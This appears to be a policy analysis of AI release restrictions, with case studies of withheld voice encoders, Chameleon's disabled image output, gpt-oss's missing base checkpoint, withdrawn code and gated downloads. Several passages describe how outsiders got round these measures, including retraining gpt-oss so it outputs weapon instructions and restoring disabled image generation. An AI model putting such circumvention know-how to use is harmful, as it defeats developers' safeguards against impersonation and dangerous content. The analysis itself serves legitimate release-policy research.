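An omission works best as a safety measure if it blocks the misuse and little else. These three omissions also block quite a lot of other uses, and the number depends on how the developer designed the model.

Voxtral has no text commands for emotion. To make it sound angry or cheerful, the user supplies a clip in which the same speaker sounds that way, as Mistral did in its own tests. People who run the public version can only choose among the moods included in the presets. They also can't use the model to translate a speech into another language in the speaker's voice, a use Mistral promotes for the hosted version.

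Besides enabling cloning, the encoder forms a general-purpose speech compression codec with its decoder. In *Voxtral TTS*, Mistral reports that this codec beats Mimi on every objective measure at similar bitrates. Outsiders can't check that result or compress their own recordings with the codec, because they have only the decoder. Kyutai avoided this problem by keeping the voice network separate from the codec. Other developers that expect to withhold cloning can separate the two at the design stage.

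Mistral's headline result of 68.4% is for voice cloning, and researchers can't reproduce it from the published files alone. They can test the hosted service, but they can't inspect the encoder or see how it handles different accents. Developers of cloned-speech detectors also have to use the service to generate samples.

Slator reported that early reactions to Voxtral on forums such as Reddit focused on the missing voice customisation. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc publicly asked ByteDance to release the encoder. The user argued that a complete release would let the community find vulnerabilities and make the system more secure, and that withholding a key component hindered research.

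The second half of that argument is sound, but the first half seems mistaken about the problem. Outside scrutiny makes software safer by exposing mistakes that the developer can correct. ByteDance's stated reason was vague, but its review of submitted voices suggests that it was worried about impersonation. When someone uses the model to impersonate another person, the model is working as intended on a voice the user shouldn't be using, so inspection would not find a bug to fix.

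These models are still useful despite the restriction. An assistant that reads out answers or articles needs only one pleasant voice, and a preset is enough for that. Hugging Face, which hosts all three models, has shown about 151,000 downloads in a single month for Kyutai's model, compared with about 1,900 for MegaTTS 3. These counts include automated and repeat downloads, so they are a poor guide to the number of people using the models.

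### What happened next

Someone found a way round the omission in two of the three cases, and in the third the developer published a substitute.

An unofficial encoder for MegaTTS 3 was public by about July 2025, roughly four months after the model. The creator of a Hugging Face demo calls the result "by no means the best" way to clone a voice, but says it works pretty well for some purposes. ByteDance hasn't changed its policy in response, and a September 2026 copy of its model card still lists the encoder as unavailable.

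An approximate workaround for Voxtral was public by 25 May 2026, two months after release. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, it took about an hour of computing on an Apple laptop-class chip for eight seconds of audio. Mistral's full system is much faster. Given a ten-second recording, it starts speaking in 70 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

Kyutai's restriction became much less useful in January 2026, when the company released the smaller model that clones any voice locally. Alibaba also released Qwen3-TTS that month with voice cloning included, as Simon Willison described on his blog. So a capable substitute was already available when Mistral withheld its encoder.

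The two workarounds reduced friction by different amounts. With a complete replacement encoder, someone can build a web page where visitors upload a clip and get a cloned voice back, as in the demonstration for MegaTTS 3, so opportunistic users need no skill. The Voxtral workaround still required some programming ability and an hour for each short clip, which probably put most of them off. It would have been little trouble for a determined user with one victim in mind, because that user needs to copy only one voice.

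Mistral withheld the encoder's weights, but its paper describes the encoder's structure and how the company trained it, as OpenAI's paper had done for GPT-2. These details make the encoder easier to rebuild, though publishing them is normal scientific practice and helps other researchers build better codecs.

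## Removed output abilities, base checkpoints and tokenizers

ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral left the weights that make voice cloning possible out of their downloads. Meta took a weaker measure with Chameleon in June 2024, publishing a model that had learned to produce images but with that ability disabled. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only as finished assistants and withheld the base checkpoints. The Chameleon and gpt-oss downloads still contained most of what seemed to be missing, and outsiders had something close to it working within three weeks.

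### Chameleon's disabled image output

In its full form, Chameleon reads and produces any mixture of text and images. Most other open models that could produce images at the time used a separate image generator. Chameleon handles both text and images in one network because it converts both into tokens. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. An illustrated page is then a single sequence of tokens, and the network learns to predict the next one, whether it belongs to a word or an image. A decoder turns the predicted image tokens back into pixels.

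Meta (2024) released two sizes of Chameleon, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, on 18 June 2024 under a research-only licence. Both accepted images but produced only text. Meta gave a safety reason for not releasing the image generation model at the time: it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly, but "we recognize that risks remain". It didn't name the risks. It hoped that researchers would use the public models to design new methods of detection and mitigation.

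Meta's use policy for Chameleon adds a legal obstacle to the technical one by forbidding people to circumvent its safety measures or enable "functionality disabled by Meta".

Within three weeks, the Generative AI Research Lab had published Anole, an image-producing version of the smaller Chameleon. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports training fewer than 40 million parameters, under 0.6% of the model, on 5,859 images. This took about half an hour on eight data-centre chips, which would probably have cost less than $20 to rent for that time. The group also released its weights, code and training data, so nobody else had to repeat the work. In the paper's examples, the model produces an egg recipe with a picture for each stage and an illustrated guide to the Armenian city of Gyumri.

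The repair took little training because Meta had left in nearly everything the network had learned about images, which the public model needed in order to understand them. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, the Anole team's follow-up post in ICLR Blogposts, reports that after training on just four pictures of human faces, the restricted model could generate images of camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four pictures of faces couldn't have taught it what a camel looks like, so that knowledge must already have been in the model Meta released.

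Training on more pictures in the same way helped little. The makers saw no improvement with 30,000 images. After they added another 100,000, the model drew better faces and waterfalls but still left out requested objects, such as a guitar someone was supposed to be holding. A 7-billion-parameter version scored above 0.39 on GenEval, a test of how well generated images match their descriptions, only after they retrained the whole network. They consider this comparable to the unreleased version of Meta's Chameleon. So the half-hour repair produced a working image generator, but probably a worse one than Meta's. The original Anole paper doesn't show how much worse, because it contains selected examples and no benchmark scores.

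Disabling an ability doesn't remove what the weights have learned. The effort needed to restore it depends on how much is missing, and can be a tiny fraction of the effort needed to train it. A developer can measure this before release by timing a few engineers as they try to restore the ability. Meta may have done this, but its release statement doesn't mention such a test.

Meta could have trained a network to read images without training it to predict them. That would have left much less image-generation ability for others to restore, but the model would have lacked the feature that made Chameleon interesting to researchers. Altering the weights to resist retraining is another option, but it has its own problems.

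The failure probably didn't matter much, and the omission can't have prevented much misuse even while it lasted. People had been able to download Stable Diffusion since 2022, so anyone who wanted to make fake pictures in 2024 didn't need Chameleon or Anole.

Leaving out image output may even have made the version in circulation slightly less safe. Meta had given its public models safety training, but Chern and colleagues warn that they did none for Anole's image output and ask users to be careful with it. If Meta had released image output with safety training, a determined user could have removed the training, but everyone else would have had it by default.

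The use policy didn't stop Anole either, although its clause about disabled functionality seems to describe the project closely. Chern and colleagues apply Chameleon's licence to their own weights and thank Meta's team for releasing the model. The clause might still deter a company with lawyers, but it is unlikely to deter anyone who already plans to break the law.

Meta's wording allowed for a later release. Hugging Face's *Chameleon* documentation, which explains how to run the model with the company's software library, lists the image generation module as "not released yet".

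### gpt-oss without its base checkpoint

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. The two models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI released only the weights from after post-training, the stage in which the models learned to reason step by step, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

A base model, from before that stage, continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story, and given a question, it may write more questions instead of answering it.

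Within about nine days of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, had published a version of the smaller model that behaves much like this. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he trained 0.3% of the parameters for four days on eight data-centre chips, which is 768 chip-hours. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger model's training at 2.1 million chip-hours and the smaller one's at almost ten times fewer, so a little over 210,000. Morris therefore used well under 1% of the chip-hours of the original training, though the comparison is rough because his chips were newer.

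Morris's version writes freely instead of reasoning step by step. It produces material that OpenAI's model would refuse to, including instructions for building a weapon, and it could recite passages from three of the six copyrighted books he tried. It still sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when a user formats the prompt as a conversation. It can also still work through reasoning problems, though less well than before.

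#### An imitation, not the original

Several people objected online that Morris had not extracted the base model. He agreed that he hadn't recovered its weights, but claimed to have recovered its distribution "with some error". A model's distribution is the probability it gives each possible next token, and two networks with different weights can produce nearly the same probabilities.

Outsiders can't measure the error because only OpenAI has the original to compare with. Morris planned to try the same thing on Alibaba's Qwen models. That should be more informative because Alibaba has published both the base and assistant versions of many of them, so researchers can compare the imitation with the original.

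How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants the model for. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse has no reason to care whether its probabilities match those of a checkpoint on OpenAI's servers. They don't even need a base model, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals and leave the rest of the assistant in place. But a researcher who wants to know what post-training did to gpt-oss needs the original checkpoint from before post-training. Morris made his base model from the post-trained release, so any difference between the two could come from his own training. Withholding the original checkpoint therefore hinders research more than misuse, when a safety measure should do the reverse.

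#### What researchers lose

Base models are better than assistants at some things. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a contest where a language model has to list facts from memory, with no searching and no fine-tuning. The base model scored 0.68 and the assistant version of the same model scored 0.57. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the weights, although they prompted the base model by text completion and the assistant through its chat format.

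Social scientists who use models to simulate people have a similar problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every pairing. The average differences are small, but they appear across model families and sizes, and the gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen. The best match came from Qwen2.5-72B, a model from an older generation. Like OpenAI, Alibaba evidently keeps some base checkpoints back. It doesn't offer base versions of the larger models in its latest generations, so nobody outside the company can check whether those would do better.

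Research on post-training also helps explain why Morris's job was so cheap. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes two regular changes in a model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up each layer. Post-training scales each matrix almost uniformly and rotates it in a coordinated way. The paper's mathematical account implies that post-training has to rely on abilities the model already acquired in its main training. If that is right, an assistant is a fairly orderly adjustment of its base model, and most of the base model is still there. Researchers need access to both the base model and the post-trained version to discover something like this.

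#### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave no reason for withholding the base checkpoints and doesn't mention them in the model card or its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). So Morris's work doesn't justify calling the omission a failed safety measure, because OpenAI never said it was a safety measure.

OpenAI's published case that the release is safe doesn't depend on the omission either. In the model card, OpenAI says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, so it tested this itself. Using in-house training tools, it trained the larger model to comply with unsafe requests, and then to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. The model still did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to matching it.

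If OpenAI could accept the risk from that version, it is hard to see what danger a base checkpoint would have added. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, out of the pretraining data, so a base checkpoint would lack that knowledge too, and Morris's training couldn't bring it back.

OpenAI may have had other motives for not releasing the base model. A base model is a good starting point for a competitor's product. It may also recite copyrighted text more readily than an assistant does, as Morris's book test suggests, and a company facing copyright suits might prefer not to release one. These are guesses, and the simplest explanation may be that OpenAI expected most customers to want an assistant.

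### A language model without its tokenizer

OpenAI published the tokenizer for gpt-oss on the same day as the weights. A toy model with a five-word vocabulary shows what would have gone wrong if OpenAI had released only the weights. Before training the toy model, its developer numbered the words as shown in the middle column below. A user who doesn't have that numbering might guess the one in the right-hand column.

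| Number | Developer's table | User's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | slept |
| 2 | cat | the |
| 3 | dog | chased |
| 4 | chased | cat |
| 5 | slept | dog |

With the developer's table, "the dog chased the" becomes 1, 3, 4, 1. The model predicts 2, which the table turns into "cat". With the guessed table, the same phrase becomes 2, 5, 3, 2, which means "cat slept dog cat" in the numbering the model learned. The weights are intact, but the model's prediction will be useless because its input is a different sentence from the one the user typed.

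A vocabulary of five words can be numbered in only 120 ways, so a patient user could try them all. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 tokens, most of them fragments of words, so trying every order is impossible. Withholding the tokenizer still has several weaknesses as a barrier to misuse.

The most practical problem with withholding a tokenizer is that developers reuse them. OpenAI says the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one it used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, with some extra tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. The older tokenizer was already public, so if OpenAI had withheld the new one, users could have tried the old one and found that nearly all of it worked. Developers don't always reuse tokenizers, though. According to the Georgia Tech slides, Meta trained Chameleon's text tokenizer from scratch.

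Even a brand-new table offers weak protection, because each token always has the same number. The numbering is therefore a simple substitution code, which people can solve from the patterns of the language. In the toy model, 1 appears more often than any other number and usually comes just before 2 or 3, which is how "the" behaves. A user who can run the model can generate as much of this coded text as they need to study. Rare tokens would be harder to work out, but the model is useful even if the user can't read all of them.

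Someone could also replace the old numbering with a new one. In the smaller gpt-oss model, the parts that depend directly on the numbering hold 1.16 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters, or about 6%. The rest of the network processes the tokens' meanings, and much of it could stay as it is. Replacing the numbering would take far more work than Anole did, but far less than training a model from scratch.

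The best reason not to withhold a tokenizer is that doing so would block every use at once. Mistral can leave out the voice encoder because it has already encoded 20 voices, and many people need only one. But hardly anyone wants a chatbot that answers only 20 pre-encoded questions, and its users would still need the tokenizer to read the replies. In Commey's model, *f*, the loss to legitimate defenders, would be close to its maximum. If the developer gave the tokenizer to approved users, any of them could pass it on, since it is a file of only a few megabytes.

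### DALL-E's codec without its main network

OpenAI made almost the reverse choice with DALL-E, an image generator that it announced in January 2021 and that works on the same principle as Chameleon. In February 2021 OpenAI published the encoder and decoder but not the 12-billion-parameter network that predicts the image tokens. People could compress a picture into tokens and restore it, but they couldn't generate a picture from a description.

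The published part was useful by itself. Researchers at Microsoft used OpenAI's encoder that year to train BEiT, a model for recognising what is in images. Other people worked on replacing the network that OpenAI had kept. In July 2021 Boris Dayma and colleagues released DALL-E mini, a much smaller imitation. Another research group had published a codec that suited them, so they used that instead of OpenAI's.

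Six months of outside work produced DALL-E mini, whose pictures were far cruder than OpenAI's, whereas Anole's makers needed half an hour of computing to get images out of Chameleon. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because OpenAI had withheld the part that costs the most to train. The delay ended by August 2022 at the latest, when Stability AI officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion and anyone could download a better image generator than the original DALL-E.

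## Withholding or withdrawing the code

Anyone who knows what a program has to do can write a replacement, so leaving out the code adds friction only until someone does. That work doesn't require training a model, whereas replacing DALL-E's missing network took months because outsiders had to train a new one. A developer can decline to publish the code, as Google DeepMind did in 2024 with its biology model AlphaFold 3, or publish it and then take it down, as Microsoft did in 2025 with its speech model VibeVoice.

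### How much of the code outsiders can rewrite

Someone writing inference code from nothing can usually draw on three sources:

- The weight files store the numbers in named tables, which show what layers the network has and how large they are.
- A configuration file lists settings that the tables don't show.
- The paper explains how the parts fit together.

*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) names the public language model that Microsoft built VibeVoice on, describes the speech components and their sizes, and gives some of the settings the model uses to generate sound.

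Papers rarely include every detail needed to rewrite withheld inference code, and one wrong step in the calculation can make a speech model produce noise. But a programmer quickly finds out when the code is wrong, because the published weights produce good output only when it is right or very nearly right. This makes inference code one of the easiest parts of a release to replace.

Training code is harder to rewrite. The weights reveal little about the training process, such as how the developer cleaned the data or when it changed the settings. The paper may not help much either. Peng and colleagues, for example, don't describe VibeVoice's training data. The only complete test of new training code is to train a model with it, which may cost far more than writing the code did.

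AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind published the weights and the code for running it in 2021, but not the training code. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes how the OpenFold project wrote its own training code and followed the procedure in the supplement to DeepMind's paper, using 44 data-centre chips. Training the full model from scratch was still too expensive, so for one stage the team used DeepMind's published weights to predict structures for the new model to learn from.

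The team was also lucky that the model reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time, because a mistake in the code would probably have shown up early. With other models, mistakes may take longer to show up.

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation, such as a podcast, of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. Users supply a recording for each speaker, and the model imitates the voices. Peng and colleagues built two versions, on language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They had 24 people rate about an hour of conversation from each of six models. The larger VibeVoice got the highest average rating, 3.76, ahead of a Google model at 3.66 and one from ElevenLabs at 3.40.

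Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the log on the model's GitHub page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms (2025) listed the code under the MIT licence that day. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, pass on and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it has no provision for withdrawing that permission.

The technical report was more restrictive. It described the model as intended only for research and development, advised against commercial use without further testing, and warned that people could use convincing fake speech for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. But the licence didn't require anyone to follow this advice. Meta's policy for Chameleon, by contrast, forbade people to restore what Meta had disabled.

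#### What Microsoft removed

On 5 September, 11 days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had found people using VibeVoice "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It cited its commitment to responsible use of AI and took down the code. It didn't describe the uses, so outsiders can't tell whether they involved fraud, fake recordings of public figures or something milder.

The removal came too late to stop copying. Community copies of the code date from 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. Ecosyste.ms had already counted three forks, which are copies under other users' accounts, on the day of the release. The MIT licence allowed this copying. A user called dsebastien later noted that the models were still available through community forks.

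Microsoft also later changed its explanation. An earlier version of the notice, still on the page in December 2025, stated that the company had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition because it had no control over the copies. The current notice omits the condition and states that Microsoft removed the code.

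About a year after the release, Microsoft's Hugging Face page for *VibeVoice-1.5B*, the smaller version, still listed 5.41 gigabytes of files, including the weights and the configuration file, but no code. Microsoft also still links to the technical report. So even if nobody had copied the code, a capable programmer would have had the usual materials for writing a replacement.

Microsoft treated the larger version differently. GitCode's *VibeVoice TTS*, a copy of the company's documentation, marks the larger model's weights as disabled, and the current list of models omits it. If the concern was impersonation, this was probably the more useful restriction, because the larger version matches the speaker in the recording more closely. It scored 0.692 on a measure of that similarity, compared with 0.548 for the smaller version, which Microsoft left available.

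The withdrawal may still have put off some opportunistic users. After 5 September, the official page no longer had a program to run, and Microsoft also disabled the online demonstration. But finding a copy of the code takes much less effort than writing it. Microsoft also lost its most convenient way to send people fixes or new safeguards for the model, since users now had to get the code from someone else.

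#### The real-time version

Microsoft released another, smaller speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, on 3 December 2025. It handles one speaker at a time and can start producing speech within about 300 milliseconds of receiving text. Microsoft published the code but limited the voices. Users could choose only from voices that Microsoft had already converted into the model's internal form, similar to the presets that Mistral supplied with Voxtral three months later. Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. Later that month, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English voice.

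Microsoft said it chose this design to "mitigate deepfake risks" and to keep the delay before the first sound short. Loading a ready-made voice does shorten the delay, because the program doesn't have to process a recording first. That explains why Microsoft supplies ready-made voices, but not why users can't make their own, since they could process a recording once, save the result and load it just as quickly afterwards. Voxtral's full system also responds quickly to a new recording. So the main reason for restricting new voices must be the worry about deepfakes.

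Microsoft's second approach is the stronger of the two. Microsoft decided what to leave out before anyone had downloaded the model, so there was no complete version of it to copy. It could also keep the code public, which preserved most ordinary uses. But the original VibeVoice was still circulating and could imitate any voice from a recording, so anyone who didn't need the faster response could use that instead.

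### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 mainly predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, a group that includes most medicines. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that people can read but a computer can't run. DeepMind didn't release the code or the weights.

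Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial work. The site allowed ten predictions a day, which DeepMind later raised to 20. It offered a fixed list of small molecules, and scientists couldn't enter their own, such as a possible new drug, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center told the magazine that this access was adequate for a cell biologist with one or two proteins to check, but not for method developers who need to run many predictions.

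#### The protest

Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. He then joined nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, submitted on 14 May. They objected that nobody could test the paper's claims about new drug-like molecules. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program of similar quality would take "months of effort", and doubted that anyone could fully check the result without better access to the original.

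The letter had more than 500 signatures when researchers at the two companies announced that they would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. By the end of May, the letter had more than 1,000. According to an update on Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024), the code and weights were available for academic use by 11 November 2024, about six months after the paper.

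Google DeepMind let anyone download the code and use it non-commercially, but shared the weights only with academics who asked for them, at its discretion. The terms for the weights date from 9 November 2024, and DeepMind had not changed them when *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) cited them.

#### Biosecurity or business

Some accounts of the episode suggest that DeepMind withheld the code for biosecurity reasons, fearing that someone might use the model to help make a biological weapon. The suggestion came from *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, who told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers many factors when it decides whether a paper can appear without its code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general practice and didn't say that biosecurity was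 the deciding factor in this case.

DeepMind's statements suggest otherwise. GEN reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety, and that they had concluded the model's benefits to science far outweighed the biosecurity risk it added. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, also distinguishes the editor's remarks from DeepMind's.

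DeepMind's stated reason was partly commercial. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces part of a *Nature* news story, reports the company's view that a website struck the right balance between allowing access for research and protecting commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs. The release terms fit this explanation well because they separate academic users from commercial ones. That distinction protects a drug business, but it is a poor way to keep out people with dangerous intentions, who may well work at universities.

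Withholding AlphaFold 3's code was therefore not a failed safety measure, but it is still useful evidence about friction, because rebuilding a model takes the same work whatever the developer's reason for withholding it.

#### The rebuilds

By June 2024, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University, which had helped create OpenFold, was using the pseudocode to build a version of AlphaFold 3. The result was OpenFold3, which Science News covered in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Other models came out sooner, including Boltz-1, which appeared in a preprint on 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind's release and six and a half months after the *Nature* paper. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), DeepMind's restrictions spurred Boltz-1's development.

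The Boltz-1 team set out to publish everything, including the training code. The evidence is mixed on how closely Boltz-1 matches AlphaFold 3, the model it imitated. *PoseX* (2025), which compares models that predict how drugs attach to proteins, describes Boltz-1's performance as competitive, but *Benchmarking open-source tools* rates the Boltz models below AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures. Boltz-2, released in June 2025 and trained on 1.2 million binding measurements, can also estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. AlphaFold 3 doesn't do this, so some drug researchers now find Boltz-2 more useful.

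These rebuilds were possible within months because DeepMind had published a detailed description and much of the necessary data was already public. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, has about 200,000 structures. The same article describes how large drug companies supported open models. They had an obvious reason to help, since DeepMind's terms exclude commercial use. Withholding something valuable gives lawful users a reason to pay for a replacement, which a misuser can then use too.

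DeepMind's terms continue to affect which model people build on. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to speed up both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The team will openly release the weights of its Boltz-2 version. It got AlphaFold 3's weights through the official process and won't release the version it made from them, so anyone who wants to use the AlphaFold 3 code has to apply to DeepMind separately.

### Withdrawal compared with non-release

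Withdrawing VibeVoice's code did not delay anyone who had already copied it, and it delayed everyone else only until they found a copy. If Microsoft had acted after two days instead of 11, there would have been fewer copies, but any one of the forks made on the first day could have supplied anyone who wanted the code.

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code for about six months. It released the code to academics after a public protest, and a few days later companies could use Boltz-1 instead. The protest worked partly because the paper had appeared in a scientific journal, whose readers expect to be able to check results. A developer that announces a model only on its own website faces less of this pressure.

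Six months overestimates the delay from withholding code alone. DeepMind also withheld the weights, so the Boltz-1 team had to train a network as well as write the program. If DeepMind had published the weights in May and left out only the inference code, outsiders would probably have needed weeks at most, because they could have skipped the training and tested their program against the real weights from the first day.

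The code is therefore a poor part to withhold when the weights are public. Withholding both may be worthwhile, because anyone rebuilding the model then has more to do, but legitimate users lose a lot. AlQuraishi told GEN that researchers had learned a great deal about how AlphaFold 2 works by analysing it directly, and that they couldn't do this with AlphaFold 3 until someone released or reproduced the weights.

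### The effect of coding agents

The scientists who wrote to *Nature* were thinking of people writing the code by hand. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have made this work much faster since 2024. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

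The inference code for a typical model is far shorter than that. But Sumner's agents were translating an existing program, and could compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Someone who has only a paper must also work out what it omits. If the weights are public, an agent can test its guesses by running the model, so a delay that once lasted weeks might now last days or less. The work also no longer needs a skilled team, because one reasonably competent person can direct the agents. This makes it more likely that somebody will rebuild the code and publish it.

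Coding agents help less when the developer has also withheld the weights. They can write the training code, but they can't remove the cost of computing or supply data that only the developer has. Faster programming could still shorten the six months considerably for a model like AlphaFold 3, which has a detailed paper and plenty of public training data. It does little to shorten the delay for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because writing the code isn't the main obstacle.

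## Request forms, gated downloads and identity checks

A developer that doesn't want to leave anything out can restrict who gets the model instead. Google DeepMind did this with the AlphaFold 3 weights, which it gives only to academics who request them. Restrictions range from a box to tick to a passport check. They are meant to turn some people away and to discourage the rest from misusing the model, because the developer knows who they are and can cut them off. How well they work depends on what users have to reveal about themselves and whether they receive a copy of the model.

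### Four kinds of gate

The least restrictive gate is a page of terms with a button to accept them. Users don't have to identify themselves, so the developer learns nothing reliable about them. If the developer later finds out who a user was, the click may help in court, because someone who accepted the terms can't easily claim ignorance of them.

Automatic approval requires slightly more from users. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the developer turns on access requests, and by default the site grants each one as soon as the user shares some personal information. The site grants access to individuals, so each member of a laboratory has to request it separately. The developer gets a list of accounts and contact details, but anyone can open a new account with a new email address.

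With manual review, someone at the developer reads each request. Genpio, a synthetic voice company, does this for a model that can clone a voice from a short clip. It accepts only people and organisations whose Hugging Face profile shows who they are and what they want to build. This is an obstacle to casual misusers, but applicants write their own profiles, so a patient fraudster can invent a plausible one. The model's page showed four downloads in a month, either because the review keeps nearly everybody out or because few people have heard of the model.

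Manual review also delays legitimate users, and sometimes they don't get access at all. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for several of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, and someone replies that other people have already uploaded ungated copies. Meta also turned down hallowheart, a user who described themselves as an academic at the Harbin Institute of Technology and wanted a Meta image model for research on robots. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked what further information would help. The university has been under US export restrictions since 2020, which may explain the refusal better than any concern about the project.

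The strictest gate combines an identity check with hosted access. The user proves who they are and then sends requests to the developer's servers, without receiving the model.

| Gate | What the developer learns about the user | What withdrawing access does |
|---|---|---|
| One click to accept terms | Nothing reliable | Nothing, because the user has the files |
| Automatic approval | An account name and contact details, possibly false | Blocks further downloads, but the user keeps the files |
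| Manual review | A name, an affiliation and a stated purpose, as far as the reviewer can check them | Blocks further downloads, but the user keeps the files |
| Hosted access with identity checks | A legal identity and, usually, what the user asks the model to do | Ends the user's access |

Revoking access to a model doesn't delete copies that users have already downloaded. Hugging Face lets a developer reject any user later, including one the site approved automatically, and a rejected user can't apply again. Genpio also reserves the right to revoke access.

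### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and began taking requests for the weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run large language models, so few could study them properly, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Academics, people at government and civil-society organisations, and industry research laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case.

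The gate lasted seven days, until somebody posted the whole package on an anonymous forum on 3 March. Copies spread quickly, and CyberScoop reported that one person proposed linking to the leaked weights from Meta's GitHub page.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company shared models like LLaMA with researchers to get their help evaluating them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. In July 2023 it offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most companies.

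Politicians were more concerned, and in June 2023 the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies in view of the model's "unrestrained availability". They pointed out that Meta had let approved researchers download the model when it could have kept it in one place and restricted access.

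The letter correctly identified where the control failed. Meta may have reviewed the applicants well, but everyone it approved received files they could copy. From then on, the control depended on every approved applicant and on the security of their computers.

### Why one recipient is enough

If a developer approves *n* people, and each independently has the same small chance *p* of leaking the files, the chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% for 100 recipients, 37% for 1,000, and less than 1% for 5,000.

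To have a 90% chance of containment with 1,000 recipients, the developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be below about 1 in 9,500. That chance includes stolen laptops, hacked university servers and files left in a shared folder, as well as deliberate leaks, and no request form can screen for all of these.

The assumption of independence is crude, because many recipients of a famous model will feel the same temptation at once, and colleagues at one laboratory may store the files on the same server. Still, the arithmetic shows why a tighter gate on downloads is hard to reconcile with the gate's purpose. A developer that approves everyone with a good reason should expect a leak, but if it keeps *n* small, as it would for a handful of trusted partners, most of the researchers it wanted to help go without access.

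Knowing the recipients' names is of limited use if everyone downloads the same file, because a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. A developer could trace leaks by making each copy slightly different. This might deter people who applied under their real names, but it wouldn't undo a leak.

A gate on downloads can still slow people down until the model leaks. Even then, finding a leaked copy takes some effort, and the file may have been tampered with. How much friction remains depends heavily on whether copies circulate openly, which depends partly on licensing.

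### Pocket TTS and the permissive licence

In 2025 Kyutai withheld the network that its speech model needed to clone a new voice. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, which can clone voices, but gated the download.

Kyutai requires users to log in, agree to share their contact information and accept conditions before they can access the files for *Pocket TTS*, according to its model card. The conditions prohibit "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent", fraudulent calls and passing off generated speech as genuine recordings. Kyutai also disclaims liability for any use that breaks these conditions.

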